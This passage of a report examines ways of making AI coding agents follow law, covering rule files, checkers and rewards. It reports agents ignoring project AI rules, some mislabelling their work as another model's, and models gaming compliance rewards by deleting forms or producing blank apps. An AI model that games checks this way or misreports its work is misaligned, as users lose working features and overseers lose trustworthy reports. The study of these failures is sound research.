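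The most detailed evidence on standing instructions concerns the rules of open-source software projects rather than laws. Many of these projects, which accept code from outside contributors, now have rules about AI-written contributions. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents obey them. They took 106 reported software problems from 49 projects and had four agents fix them and prepare contributions. Each problem tested one kind of rule: a ban on AI contributions, a requirement to disclose AI use, a requirement to complete certain checks before submission, or a step reserved for a human.

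Without help, agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). The researchers then tried three kinds of help. They added a general reminder to AGENTS.md that contributions must follow the project's AI policy, quoted the exact rule in the same file, or sent the agent a message after it had finished, naming the broken rule and asking for a correction. The table shows how often the agents complied with two of the four kinds of rule.

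| Rule | Model | Unaided | Reminder | Rule quoted | After a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 14% | 20% | 81% |
| Disclose AI use | GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% | 55% |
| Disclose AI use | GPT-5.5 | 40% | 60% | 76% | 96% |
| Disclose AI use | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 37% | 77% | 97% |
| Run the checks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 48% | 46% | 97% |
| Run the checks | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 8% | 100% |
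| Run the checks | GPT-5.5 | 92% | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Run the checks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 46% | 42% | 90% |

Quoting the disclosure rule helped three of the four agents, but quoting the rule about checks made no clear difference to any of them. According to the paper's introduction, reminders and quotations raised the share of agents that run the checks to 90% or more, but its results show that only the message sent afterwards did. If the same holds for businesses, writing "run an accessibility check before you finish" in a standing instruction file may achieve little. A program that detects the missing check and sends the agent back to run it would probably do more. But in the experiment, the message always named the right rule because the researchers had already assessed the run. A business would need a reliable checker to do the same.

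The agents rarely obeyed bans on contributions. On their own, none declined to contribute. When the ban was quoted to them, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the others never did. After a message asked them to withdraw a banned contribution, they did so in 13 of 117 runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to add to their work but resist instructions to undo it.

The test of bans was strict because the agents worked in a closed test environment where finished code with a description counted as a submission. An agent that delivered a fix with a warning about the ban would fail, even though the user might still want the code for private use. The researchers also suggest that stronger models are less likely to withdraw, but part of their evidence is a comparison of 0 withdrawals in 30 runs with 2 in 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

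Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude's. The researchers recommend that the program that calls the model insert the model's name, which the program already has. An app builder could likewise insert a trader's name and postal address, so that these details don't depend on the model.

### Adding the text of the law to the prompt

To retrieve legal text for a model, a program first identifies the topics a task involves, such as marketing emails. It then searches a collection of laws for the relevant provisions and adds them to the prompt before the model starts work.

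A search for the relevant law can fail if the request gives no hint of the legal issue. For example, "Build a sign-up page" doesn't mention consent, so a search for similar words may find no provisions on it. Even when the model has the right provision, it may fail to connect it to its own code, as may have happened in EU-Agent-Bench.

Retrieval should help most with rules the model hasn't learned, such as the details of the Saudi implementing regulations. For rules it has learned, the retrieved text mainly serves as a reminder, and naming the topic may work nearly as well, as naming the risks did in the security tests by Xu and colleagues.

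It might be better to search after the model has written a draft. A tick box for marketing emails in the draft is a much clearer sign that the consent rule matters than anything in the grocer's request.

### Checking the page and repairing it

*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) applies this approach to accessibility. The system runs the checker axe-core on an existing web page, and a language model looks for faults of meaning, such as a picture whose description is just "image". Each fault receives a severity score from 1 to 5. The system then gives a language model the faulty code, the relevant WCAG guideline and any other information needed, such as the actual colours. The model writes a correction, which the system checks. If a fault remains, the model gets the result of the check and one more attempt. The system keeps the version with the lowest severity score, even if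 that is the original.

With GPT-4, AccessGuru cut the average severity score by 84% on 250 faults that a checker can detect and fully corrected 204 of them. The best earlier prompting method cut the score by 50% with the same model. Without the second attempt, AccessGuru's reduction with GPT-4 was 72%. The second attempt mattered more for Mistral-7B, a much smaller and cheaper model, raising its reduction from 50% to 82%, close to GPT-4's.

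Two people with accessibility experience also assessed GPT-4's corrections to 55 faults of meaning by hand, and judged that it had resolved 53. Its corrections to link texts were less similar than most to those that human developers wrote, probably because it couldn't open the linked file. Replacing "Click here" with "Download quarterly report", for example, requires information about what the link leads to.

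AccessGuru corrects separate pieces of code without reassembling them into a working page. Repairs inside real projects are harder. *A11y-Bench* (Tschoner, 2025) collected 51 accessibility bugs from three open-source projects and ran each project's own tests on the attempted repairs. Three open-weight models fully resolved only one bug between them. These models are now old, but the contrast with AccessGuru shows how much a result depends on whether the repaired software has to work.

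Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WebAccessVL*, combined a checker with training. They corrected 1,500 synthetic web pages by hand, which took 7 to 10 minutes per page. They then used 500 pairs of original and corrected pages to *fine-tune* several models (train existing models further on chosen examples). Each model learns to produce the corrected code from a page's original code, a screenshot and a report from IBM's checker. When it repairs a new page, the checker examines the result and the model can try again.

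On the other 1,000 pages, violations fell from an average of 5.34 per page to 0.21 with the best model, Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5, which had WCAG instructions but no special training, left 1.68. Most of the improvement came from the training itself:

| Version of Gemma 3 | Violations per page |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.43 |
| Trained on the 500 corrected pages | 0.44 |
| Also trained to use the checker's report | 0.35 |
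| Also allowed repeated repairs | 0.21 |

The same IBM checker guided the human corrections, supplied the reports and counted the remaining violations, so the result partly measures how well the model learned to satisfy that checker.

It is also unclear how well the repaired pages kept their design. The paper claims that 90% kept their visual structure, but its results table gives 1.9% for the best model. The measure may be faulty, because some untrained models that hardly changed the code also scored only about 2%. In a separate comparison, 30 people chose which of three repaired pages best preserved the original. They picked the trained model's page in 195 of 390 choices, GPT-5's in 119 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 76. Neither measure shows whether buttons and forms still worked.

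### Turning legal provisions into tests

Accessibility researchers can use existing checkers, but most laws have none. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write them. For each article of a law, GPT-5 writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions and a small program that sets out when the article applies, what it requires and how it affects other articles. A verification step scores the program for faults such as missing exceptions and sends it back for improvement, usually up to ten times.

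The system splits each question into who must act, what they must do, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers each part "true", "false" or "no information", and the program works out the verdict from those answers. In one case, a Korean agency gave 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but published the details only in October 2021. A language model judging the case directly found no breach because the agency had published the details. The system caught the delay because its checklist included whether people could look up the details at any time.

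The researchers scored how well the system identified the articles a case violated, on a scale out of 100 that penalises both missed breaches and false alarms. It scored 90.7 on the EU AI Act, compared with 87.6 for the best alternative, 61.2 on the GDPR, compared with 57.8, and 55.3 on Korea's privacy law, compared with 43.0. Judging from the figures for the Korean cases, the system found about 80% of the breaches, but more than half of its alarms were false. That might be accurate enough to show a lawyer where to look, but not to block a shop from going online.

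The system judges written descriptions of cases, not software. Before it could assess the grocer's page, another program would have to establish facts such as "the advertising tracker loads before the visitor answers". The system also doesn't find a breach when information is missing. That may suit a legal case, where the regulator has to prove a breach, but a list of the unanswered questions would help a shopkeeper more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their verification step shows only that the programs are well formed, not that they preserve the meaning of the law.

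### Training with a checker as the reward

Fine-tuning needs corrected examples, which take time to make, while reinforcement learning needs only requests and a program to score the model's outputs. The model produces several outputs for each request, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*A11YN* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied this to accessibility. GPT-4o-mini wrote 6,800 requests for web pages, and a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote six pages for each. Axe-core checked the pages. Each page started with 2 points and lost 0.1 to 0.4 for each faulty element, depending on severity, down to a minimum of zero. A page with three serious faults (0.3 each) and one critical fault (0.4) would score 2 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.7.

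On 300 new requests modelled on real web pages, training reduced severity-weighted violations per page element from 0.38 to 0.15. The original model scored 0.21 with the FeedA11y repair loop. GPT-4.1 scored 0.27 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.29. The trained model needs no repair loop, so each page costs less to produce.

The legal benefit is smaller than these figures suggest. More than half of the reduction in faulty elements came from one rule, which requires all content to sit inside marked regions such as a header or main section. Axe-core classes this rule as good practice, not a WCAG requirement. Contrast failures, which do violate WCAG, fell by about 40%, from 702 to 418. In addition, the training reward and the final score used the same checker and relative weights.

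The reward did not depend on whether the page worked or contained what the user asked for, so an empty page with a valid basic structure would have earned close to the full 2 points. The model did not start producing empty pages, and GPT-4.1 rated the appearance and content of its pages 3.6 out of 5, the same as before training. One reason may be that the training also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. But the published figures imply that its pages had about a tenth fewer elements after training, and nobody tested whether they worked.

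### Training models to reason about written rules

Developers have also used written principles to train models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its preferences provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

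Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to recall the rules as it reasons. A model answers requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt and discusses them in its reasoning. Another model selects the best responses. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on those responses, so that it learns to bring up the rules without being shown them. During later reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers.

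This is close to what the grocer needs, a model that recalls the consent rule when it writes a sign-up form. But OpenAI mainly used the method to improve how models respond to harmful requests. Unlike the grocer's request, those often indicate which rule is relevant.

*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied similar training to privacy law, using the roughly 6,300 PrivaCI-Bench cases on the GDPR, HIPAA and the EU AI Act. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning on the training cases, and a program kept the responses that passed its checks. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, OpenThinker-7B, on those responses, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct verdict (permitted, prohibited or not applicable) and 0 for a wrong one.

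Average accuracy rose from 79.7% to 87.4% after fine-tuning and to 88.3% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the gain came from imitating the larger model. The final rise is less impressive than it looks. Most of it came from one additional correct answer on the HIPAA test, which had only about 42 cases but affected the average as much as the test for any other law.

This training improves legal knowledge, which leading models mostly have already. A model could learn to say that pre-ticked boxes are unlawful and still include them in the pages it writes. To close the gap between knowing the law and applying it, the reward would have to depend on the pages the model produces.

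Rewarding models for their conduct looks more promising. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025) trained models on about 700 synthetic examples of when to disclose information. The models made fewer inappropriate disclosures without getting worse at their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark that covers actions and tool calls. The examples concerned social norms about privacy rather than statutes, but similar training could use legal duties.

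### How a model can game the reward

To keep a model from producing lawful but useless pages, a developer could reward both function and compliance:

R = F − λV

R is the reward, F is the share of functional tests that the page passes, V is the number of violations, and λ is how much each violation reduces the reward.

Suppose the grocer's site has a cancellation form with four unlabelled fields, and λ is 0.1. Ten functional tests cover the site, and one checks whether a user can cancel a subscription.

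| Version of the site | F | V | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with four unlabelled fields | 1.0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Form with useful labels | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Form with labels "Field 1" to "Field 4" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| No cancellation form | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Deleting the form raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.9, although it leaves customers unable to cancel and would break German law if the site had no other cancellation button. Labelling the fields properly would score even higher, but training can reinforce only the kinds of pages the model produces. In A11YN's method, the model writes six pages and training compares them. If five pages keep the faulty form and one leaves it out, the average reward is 0.65. The page without the form is 2.2 standard deviations above that average, so training pushes the model strongly towards leaving the form out.

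Deleting a feature raises the reward whenever λ times the number of violations removed is greater than the loss in F. Lowering λ to 0.02 would stop deletion from raising the reward here, but then fixing all four violations would raise it by only 0.08. If none of the functional tests covered cancellation, deleting the form would score 1.0, as much as repairing it. Counting violations per element wouldn't help either, because a model could lower that rate by adding harmless elements.

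Models have taken shortcuts like this in experiments. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a small model to write web apps. When the reward came only from a compiler and a program that flags coding errors, about 74% of the apps compiled. But the model had learned to write a tidy outline, such as a header and a few fields, followed by filler, and the apps displayed a blank page. The problem was solved by adding a language model that judged whether the code did what the user asked.

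Even without training, models may delete faulty elements instead of repairing them. Fathallah and colleagues found that this happened often with the earlier prompting methods they tested. In one case, code with sixteen elements came back with nine.

A better reward requires essential features. If the law requires a way to cancel, omitting it should count as a violation, and a page that doesn't let customers subscribe should score zero however few violations it has. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) uses a similar reward for AI-generated interfaces, with a quality score, a series of failure checks and a multiplier for accessibility. An automated auditor compared the rewards with what happened in the tasks and revised the formula over two rounds.

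*WebUIProof* (2026) uses an agent that clicks through each page and fills in its forms. The method also gives a small bonus for more elaborate code, to discourage overly minimal pages. The agent would catch the missing cancellation form if its tests included cancelling. The bonus is riskier because a model could earn it by adding unnecessary components.

### What a program can score and what needs judgement

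For most duties, a program can test some points while others need a person:

| Duty | What a program can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Label form fields | Whether the code connects a label to each field | Whether the label tells customers what to enter |
| Get active consent to marketing | Whether the box starts empty | Whether the shop needs consent for these emails |
| Use a clear order button in the EU | Whether it says "order with obligation to pay" | Whether different words are equally clear |
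| Do not track visitors before consent | Which servers the page contacts before a click | Whether the service strictly needs a particular cookie |
| Let customers cancel easily | Whether a test customer can cancel online | Whether the route is easy enough |
| Do not mislead | Whether "3 boxes left" matches the stock records | Whether a true statement still gives a false impression |

If developers reward only what programs can test, they should expect models to improve on the middle column and possibly get worse on the right-hand column. A shop could have the correct order button and a working cancellation form and still mislead customers throughout.

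Language models can judge some of the remaining points. Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) planted semantic accessibility faults in web pages, and model judges found 80% to 92% of them. This result doesn't show how often the judges would wrongly flag good pages. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a trained critic that looks for both accessibility barriers and dark patterns. Such a critic could supply a reward for training.

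A judge that is right 90% of the time is more useful for spot checks than as a training reward. Its errors in a spot check affect individual pages, but a model trained on thousands of its scores can learn which unlawful designs it tends to pass. Developers could limit this by having lawyers assess a random sample of pages during training and keeping a separate judge for the final test.

### When the law changes after training

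A model trained on lawful pages can learn practices that later become unlawful. For example, many German online shops have needed an online withdrawal function since June 2026. The better a model learned to imitate lawful shops from before then, the more reliably it would leave that function out.

The other methods are easier to update than a trained model. A company can edit a standing instruction in minutes, replace a provision in a collection of laws or add a test to a checker. With a system like Code-as-Auditor, it could regenerate the programs for an amended article and any articles that refer to it, though a lawyer would still have to check the result. Retraining takes longer, and businesses may keep using the old version of a model after the new one comes out.

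Outdated training can lead a model to break the law when a new law adds a duty or bans something that used to be lawful, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act would. But a model that learned the FTC's click-to-cancel rule before a court struck it down would build pages stricter than federal law requires, which does customers no harm.

It therefore makes sense to train models in habits that stay useful when the law changes, such as looking up the current rules before building a shop and testing the page afterwards. The rules can stay in a dated collection outside the model. Agents rarely opened the contribution rules, which suggests they don't yet have the habit of looking rules up. Yang and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to reward compliance with such rules, and their benchmark could measure whether this works.

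Neither retraining nor new instructions will correct pages already online. Only a check repeated after the law changes would find a missing withdrawal function in an existing shop.

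## How can a model tell which place's law applies?

A model that looks up the current rules still has to work out which place's rules apply. Suppose a company in Austin, Texas, sells a monthly box of hot sauces to subscribers in Berlin and San Francisco. It has 12 employees and takes in $3 million a year. The owner hires a freelancer in Manila, who asks a coding agent to build the online shop. The agent can infer almost nothing about the shop's legal obligations from the freelancer's location, because they depend on where the customers are, where the company is based, whom it targets and what it sells.

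### How far each law reaches

Article 3 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers businesses established in the EU, wherever they process data, and businesses elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A business counts as offering goods or services to people in the EU only if it evidently intends to serve them, so a website that people in Berlin can open isn't enough by itself. One sign of this intent is letting customers order in an EU language or currency that is not the business's own.

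The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists more signs in its guidelines, including a ".de" web address, advertising aimed at an EU country, and delivery there. One example is a Turkish photo-album website that takes euros, works in four EU languages and delivers to Germany. The GDPR applies to the website, which must also appoint a representative in the EU. The same is true of the Texas shop if it has German pages, euro prices and delivery to Berlin. Using a data-processing firm in the EU would not by itself bring a foreign shop under the GDPR.

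A coding agent might add some of these signs without being asked, and its design choices can change which law applies. If it gives a US-only shop an automatic German translation and a currency menu that includes euros, the shop starts to look as though it targets Germany. An advertising tracker could matter even more, because the rule on monitoring doesn't expressly require an intention to target people in the EU. The EDPB says that behavioural advertising and cookie tracking can count as monitoring, but that not all online data collection does.

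A separate EU regulation, Rome I, decides whose law governs a contract. Under Article 6, the law of the country where a consumer habitually lives governs the contract if the seller directs its business to that country. A model drafting terms for a Texas company may well write that Texas law governs every sale. If the company directs its business to Germany, that clause can't take away the mandatory protections that a Berlin customer has under German law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the chosen law applies. If the company did not direct its business to Germany and a Berliner ordered anyway, Texas law would normally govern the sale.

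Rome I binds courts in the EU, except in Denmark. A Texas court would use its own rules to choose the law.

California's privacy law also depends on the size of the business. According to the CPPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the California Privacy Protection Agency, the law covers a for-profit company that does business in California and meets any of three thresholds:

- It has yearly revenue of at least $26.625 million.
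- It buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 Californian residents or households.
- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing Californians' data.

A company doesn't need an office in California to do business there. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that online sales to Californians may count as doing business in the state, although the law doesn't expressly say so.

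With $3 million in revenue, the hot sauce company is far below the first threshold. But an advertising tracker could take it over the second if about 274 different Californians visited the site each day for a year. Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024) reports that the revenue threshold rose in January 2025 from $25 million and that the agency must adjust it every two years, so the next change is due in January 2027.

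Each of these laws looks for a different connection to the customer:

| Law | Connection to the customer | Connection to a business based elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The customer is in the EU at the time | It offers them goods or services, or monitors their behaviour |
| Rome I | The customer habitually lives in the country | It directs its business to that country |
| California's privacy law | The customer is a California resident, even while temporarily away | It does business in California and meets a threshold |

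Suppose a San Franciscan staying at a hotel in Berlin orders a box from the Texas shop. California's privacy law still protects this customer if the law covers the shop, and German contract law doesn't apply, because the customer doesn't live in Germany. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies. The EDPB says the GDPR does not cover an Australian news service when a subscriber travels to Germany, but that service is offered only in Australia, while the Texas shop also targets people in Germany.

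### The facts a model needs

Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could work out the jurisdiction from location data, information about the user or deployer, and legal agreements. For a website, the user's location is a poor guide to which law applies, as the example of the freelancer in Manila shows. The model needs facts about the business and its customers, and it can find only some of them itself.

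| Fact | Why it matters | Where the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company is based | The GDPR applies automatically to a business established in the EU | Sometimes in the project files; otherwise it must ask |
| Where the company delivers and advertises | This helps show whether it targets Germany | The settings of an existing shop; for a new shop, it must ask |
| What the company sells | Some goods, such as fresh vegetables, carry no right of withdrawal in the EU | The request or the product list |
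| Number of employees and revenue | The European Accessibility Act exempts very small service businesses, and California's privacy law has a revenue threshold | It must ask |
| Which trackers the site uses | They may require consent or a way to opt out | The code |
| How many Californians' data the company shares | It may meet California's second threshold | Visitor statistics, if the shop is already running |
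| Where each customer lives | This helps decide whose contract law applies | The customer, at checkout |

The last two facts don't exist when the agent builds a new shop. The agent can only write code that responds to them later, such as a checkout that uses the customer's country to choose the right notices.

With the facts in hand, the agent would have to build different things for the two cities:

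| Part of the site | Customer in Berlin | Customer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Order button | "Zahlungspflichtig bestellen" ("order with obligation to pay") or something equally clear | No set wording |
| Changing one's mind | An online withdrawal function | No general right to withdraw |
| Ending the subscription | A cancellation button that works without an account | A way to cancel online |
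| Advertising trackers | Off until the customer agrees | On unless the customer opts out, if the company meets a California threshold |
| Privacy notice | Names the company's EU representative and its legal basis for using the data | Explains Californian privacy rights, if the company meets a threshold |

If the owner hasn't appointed an EU representative, the agent can't invent one, so it should leave a clearly marked gap and explain what belongs there.

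### More than one layer of law

For the Berlin customer, EU law requires the withdrawal function and German law requires the cancellation button. A model that identifies the customer only as being in the EU would leave out the button. In San Francisco, both US federal law and Californian law apply to the subscription.

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) presents an agent for a place with even more layers of law. The agent checks texts against three Canadian federal documents, four Quebec statutes, three documents from the city of Trois-Rivières and three international treaties. Quebec's privacy law for businesses generally replaces the federal one within the province, but the federal law applies when a business sends personal data across the provincial border.

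The agent judges every text against the same legal summary, without working out which layer applies. Its program divides the 13 documents into 847 passages and finds the three closest to a fixed question about the key points of the document. A language model then summarises those three passages once. The agent would therefore use the same legal background for a text about a city by-law and a text about customer data.

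The agent correctly sorted all 15 test texts into lawful and unlawful, but the test was easy. The texts were fictional government statements, and the unlawful ones were blunt. One announced an embargo on all medicine exports to another country, including essential medicines for civilians, which a model could probably recognise as unlawful without any legal documents. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge this, and note that an agent with a true accuracy of about 80% could still get a perfect score on 15 texts. For the hot sauce shop, their list of documents is more useful than their score, because it shows how many sources a model may have to consult for one address.

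### One strict site for everyone

The simplest design is to follow the strictest rule everywhere. The agent builds one site, so there is only one version to test and nobody has to guess where a visitor is. This works well for some duties. If the shop meets WCAG for customers in Berlin, customers in San Francisco benefit too. An unticked marketing checkbox and an easy cancellation button are lawful in both cities.

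The approach fails when neither place's rule is stricter in every respect. Under the regulations of the CPPA (2026), a European cookie banner alone doesn't satisfy California, even though the EU's consent rule for trackers sounds stricter than California's opt-out, because cookies concern the collection of data and the Californian right concerns its sale and sharing. A covered company must respect browsers' opt-out signals and must usually also offer a link with one of a few set labels, such as "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". It must generally wait at least 12 months before asking someone who has opted out to opt back in, so a European banner that asks again after six months could break the Californian rule.

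California enforces these rules. Kelley Drye's *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt Out Rights* (2026) describes an order against PlayOn, which had sent people to the advertising industry's opt-out pages, where they could not opt out with PlayOn directly. The agency also objected to the company's cookie banner.

The shop could still meet both sets of privacy rules on one site by adding the Californian link and signal to the European banner. Regulators try to make such combinations possible. The CPPA (2022) wrote that its proposed regulations took other jurisdictions' privacy laws into account. But a combined site applies every rule everywhere instead of only the strictest one, and each new country adds more links and notices to the page.

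Wording required by law is harder to combine. German customers need a button that makes the obligation to pay clear, but a German label would confuse most customers in San Francisco. If the site's legal notice gives every customer 14 days to withdraw, the company has promised its American customers something that US federal law does not require. It must then either pay for those returns or risk having misled people.

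When legal duties conflict, an agent instructed to follow the strictest rule may not be able to tell whether to delete a record or keep it. The GDPR requires the company to delete personal data it no longer needs, while US tax law may require it to keep sales records for years. Deleting a Berlin customer's invoice early could break the US rule. Keeping it requires a legal basis under the GDPR, and a US statute can't provide the "legal obligation" basis, because Article 6 recognises only obligations under EU or member state law. The company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests instead, but someone has to assess whether it can.

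### A different site for each place

The agent could instead vary the site by location. This avoids unnecessary restrictions and shows each customer the right wording, but the software has to determine where the customer is.

A website has to either load or block trackers as soon as the page opens, when the only clue to the visitor's location is usually an IP address, which may be misleading. Someone in Berlin using a VPN server in Texas would appear to be in Texas, and the trackers would load without consent. Keeping trackers off until the visitor consents is safer whenever the location is uncertain, though it reduces the advertising data collected.

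The store can leave the choice of contract terms until checkout, when the customer enters an address. But the delivery address doesn't always show which law applies. Someone from San Francisco who sends a box to a friend in Berlin is still a Californian consumer, so the store should ask where the buyer lives if the delivery and billing countries differ.

Tailoring content to particular places can also hide information from people elsewhere. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, examined the privacy policies of 123 large companies in January 2026. Many policies described a practice clearly only in a section for one region, and more vaguely in the general part. For example, the statement that a company sells personal data might appear only under a heading for California residents. A reader in Texas could easily skip that section, although the company may sell Texans' data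 too.

Brackin found 282 possible cases at 77 companies, or 62.6% of the sample. A more conservative count, limited to categories that Brackin could check against an older set of human labels, gave 138 cases at 54 companies (44%). Three language models classified the passages by majority vote. They agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the human labels (0.629, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentages don't describe ordinary websites, because the companies were chosen for their size and importance, and small firms often have no regional sections.

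Brackin infers from research on how people use headings that readers skip sections about other places. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Some statements should also be limited to one region. For example, if a company stores only European customers' data in Ireland, that fact belongs in the European section.

Brackin proposes that the main text describe every practice that affects all users, and that regional sections contain only the procedures for using local rights. For the hot sauce shop, the main text could state that the company shares browsing data with advertisers, and the Californian section could explain how to opt out. This would make policies longer, and few people read them as it is. Californians would also have to look in two places instead of one, though cross-references would solve most of that problem. The proposal matters for AI-written notices because a model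 that has learned from large companies' policies may copy their structure.

### Asking first or stating an assumption

Both designs need facts that the request may not contain. The agent can ask for them or make an assumption and tell the user.

Asking is better when the answer would change much of the site. The agent should ask questions a shop owner can answer, such as "Where will you deliver?", rather than "Does the GDPR apply to you?", which leaves the owner to work out the law. Three questions, about delivery countries, number of employees and revenue, would settle most of what the agent can't find in the hot sauce company's files.

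Models may not be good at asking questions. *DLawBench* (2026) tests them in multi-turn legal consultations. On Chinese law, the eight top-ranked models scored 0.80 to 0.90 out of 1 for covering the facts, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for inquiry, where GPT-5.5 scored highest. People expect questions in a legal consultation more than when they tell a coding agent to build an online shop, so the agent may ask even less.

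When the owner has left the agent to work alone, nobody can answer its questions, so it has to make an assumption, such as that the company delivers only within the United States. It should state that assumption at the top of its final message, not in a code comment.

The agent can also build the assumption into the shop, since the owner may forget a written one. If it assumes American customers only, the checkout should accept only American addresses. The owner then has to change a setting before anyone in Germany can order. That setting is a good place for a warning that the order button, the cancellation process and the trackers need to change first.

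For the hot sauce company, a mix of these approaches seems best. The agent would ask which countries the company delivers to, build one accessible site with easy cancellation for everyone, keep trackers off until visitors agree to them, and vary the order button and legal notices at checkout. Leaving out advertising trackers would make the site simpler and keep the company well below California's data threshold.

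### Do models identify the right place?

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that when a question doesn't name a place, the language it is written in influences which jurisdiction a chatbot assumes, and that the assumption can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. In Texas, where many business owners speak Spanish, an owner who describes their shop in Spanish might get a web page designed for Spain or Mexico, though the study tested answers to questions, not websites.

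*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer requests for information, includes a check for American defaults. When the jurisdiction is unknown, an answer fails if it presents US institutions, dollar amounts or laws as though they applied everywhere, and passes if it makes clear that they are specific to the United States. A similar check would suit websites, because a model could pass by stating its assumption, without having to guess the jurisdiction correctly.

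Other tests name the place in advance. *Place Matters* (2025) compares how often models invent law for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and tells the model which city each question concerns. CrossLex, by Yang and colleagues, covers 55 legal issues and deliberately includes wrong answers based on confusing one jurisdiction with another. It shows whether a model can distinguish the laws of several named places, but a shop owner's request may not name a place.

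No published test appears to check whether models choose the right jurisdiction's law when they produce code or content. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of how well AI systems determine jurisdiction, and a simple one could use the Texas shop. Researchers could keep the business the same and change only the language of the request or the user's apparent location, which should leave the site's legal features unchanged. They could also keep the user the same and add Berlin to the delivery list, which should change the order button, the withdrawal function and the trackers. A third version could leave out the delivery countries to see whether the agent asks for them or limits the shop to the countries it has assumed.

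## How far should law serve as a target for AI alignment?

Suppose a coding agent works out that German law protects the grocer's customers, and the grocer asks it to tick the marketing box anyway. The agent's response depends on its *alignment*, meaning how its developer has tried to make it behave and whose wishes or rules it follows.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) compares three possible targets for alignment. An *intent-aligned* model does what its user wants, so if the user asks for a pre-ticked box, it ticks the box. A *value-aligned* model also respects ethical limits, which its developer usually chooses, so whether it ticks the box depends on what the developer thinks of pre-ticked boxes. A *law-aligned* model serves its user within the limits of the law, so it leaves the box empty for German customers but may tick it for customers in Ohio.

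### Three proposals for using law

In *Law-following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents refuse to break the law, even for the people they work for. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this helps their principal and they expect to get away with it. A henchman still obeys many laws, because fines and lawsuits would hurt its principal. It would tick the grocer's box only if no regulator was likely to notice.

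The proposal mainly addresses cases with much higher stakes than a vegetable shop. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about a government replacing its staff with AI agents that would follow unlawful orders, which human officials sometimes refuse. They consider the core of constitutional, criminal and tort law far more important than niche rules, and they are unsure whether private businesses should have to use law-following agents. They also focus on what agents do rather than on the content models generate, because agents can break the law in more ways. Their article therefore doesn't settle whether a model must build a lawful cancellation button.

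Kolt and colleagues apply legal alignment more broadly. Their examples include an AI system that makes no fraudulent claims when it markets a product and one that respects copyright when it builds a website. They also suggest using more than the content of legal rules: models could borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, and developers could use legal relationships, such as that between an employer and an employee, as a pattern for how a model should serve its user.

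*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) develops this last idea. Earlier writers mostly treated law as an umpire that penalises bad conduct, and Boeglin thinks it could also be a coach. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best available room costs $1,000, and an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, would require the assistant to put the user's interests ahead of its developer's commission. Contract law would help it interpret the request using past bookings and ordinary practice. Criminal law would forbid blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

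Agency law would also help the grocer. Under American law, an agent who should realise that an instruction has two possible meanings must ordinarily ask before acting. The grocer's instruction, "Add a box for our newsletter", doesn't specify whether the box starts ticked, so a model that followed this rule would either ask or choose the version that is lawful everywhere.

### Why law rather than a company's own principles

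At present, the limits on what a model will do for its users are set mostly by the company that trains it. Kolt and colleagues object that companies make these choices with little public input. In a democracy, people can elect legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, which gives the resulting rules a better claim to bind everyone.

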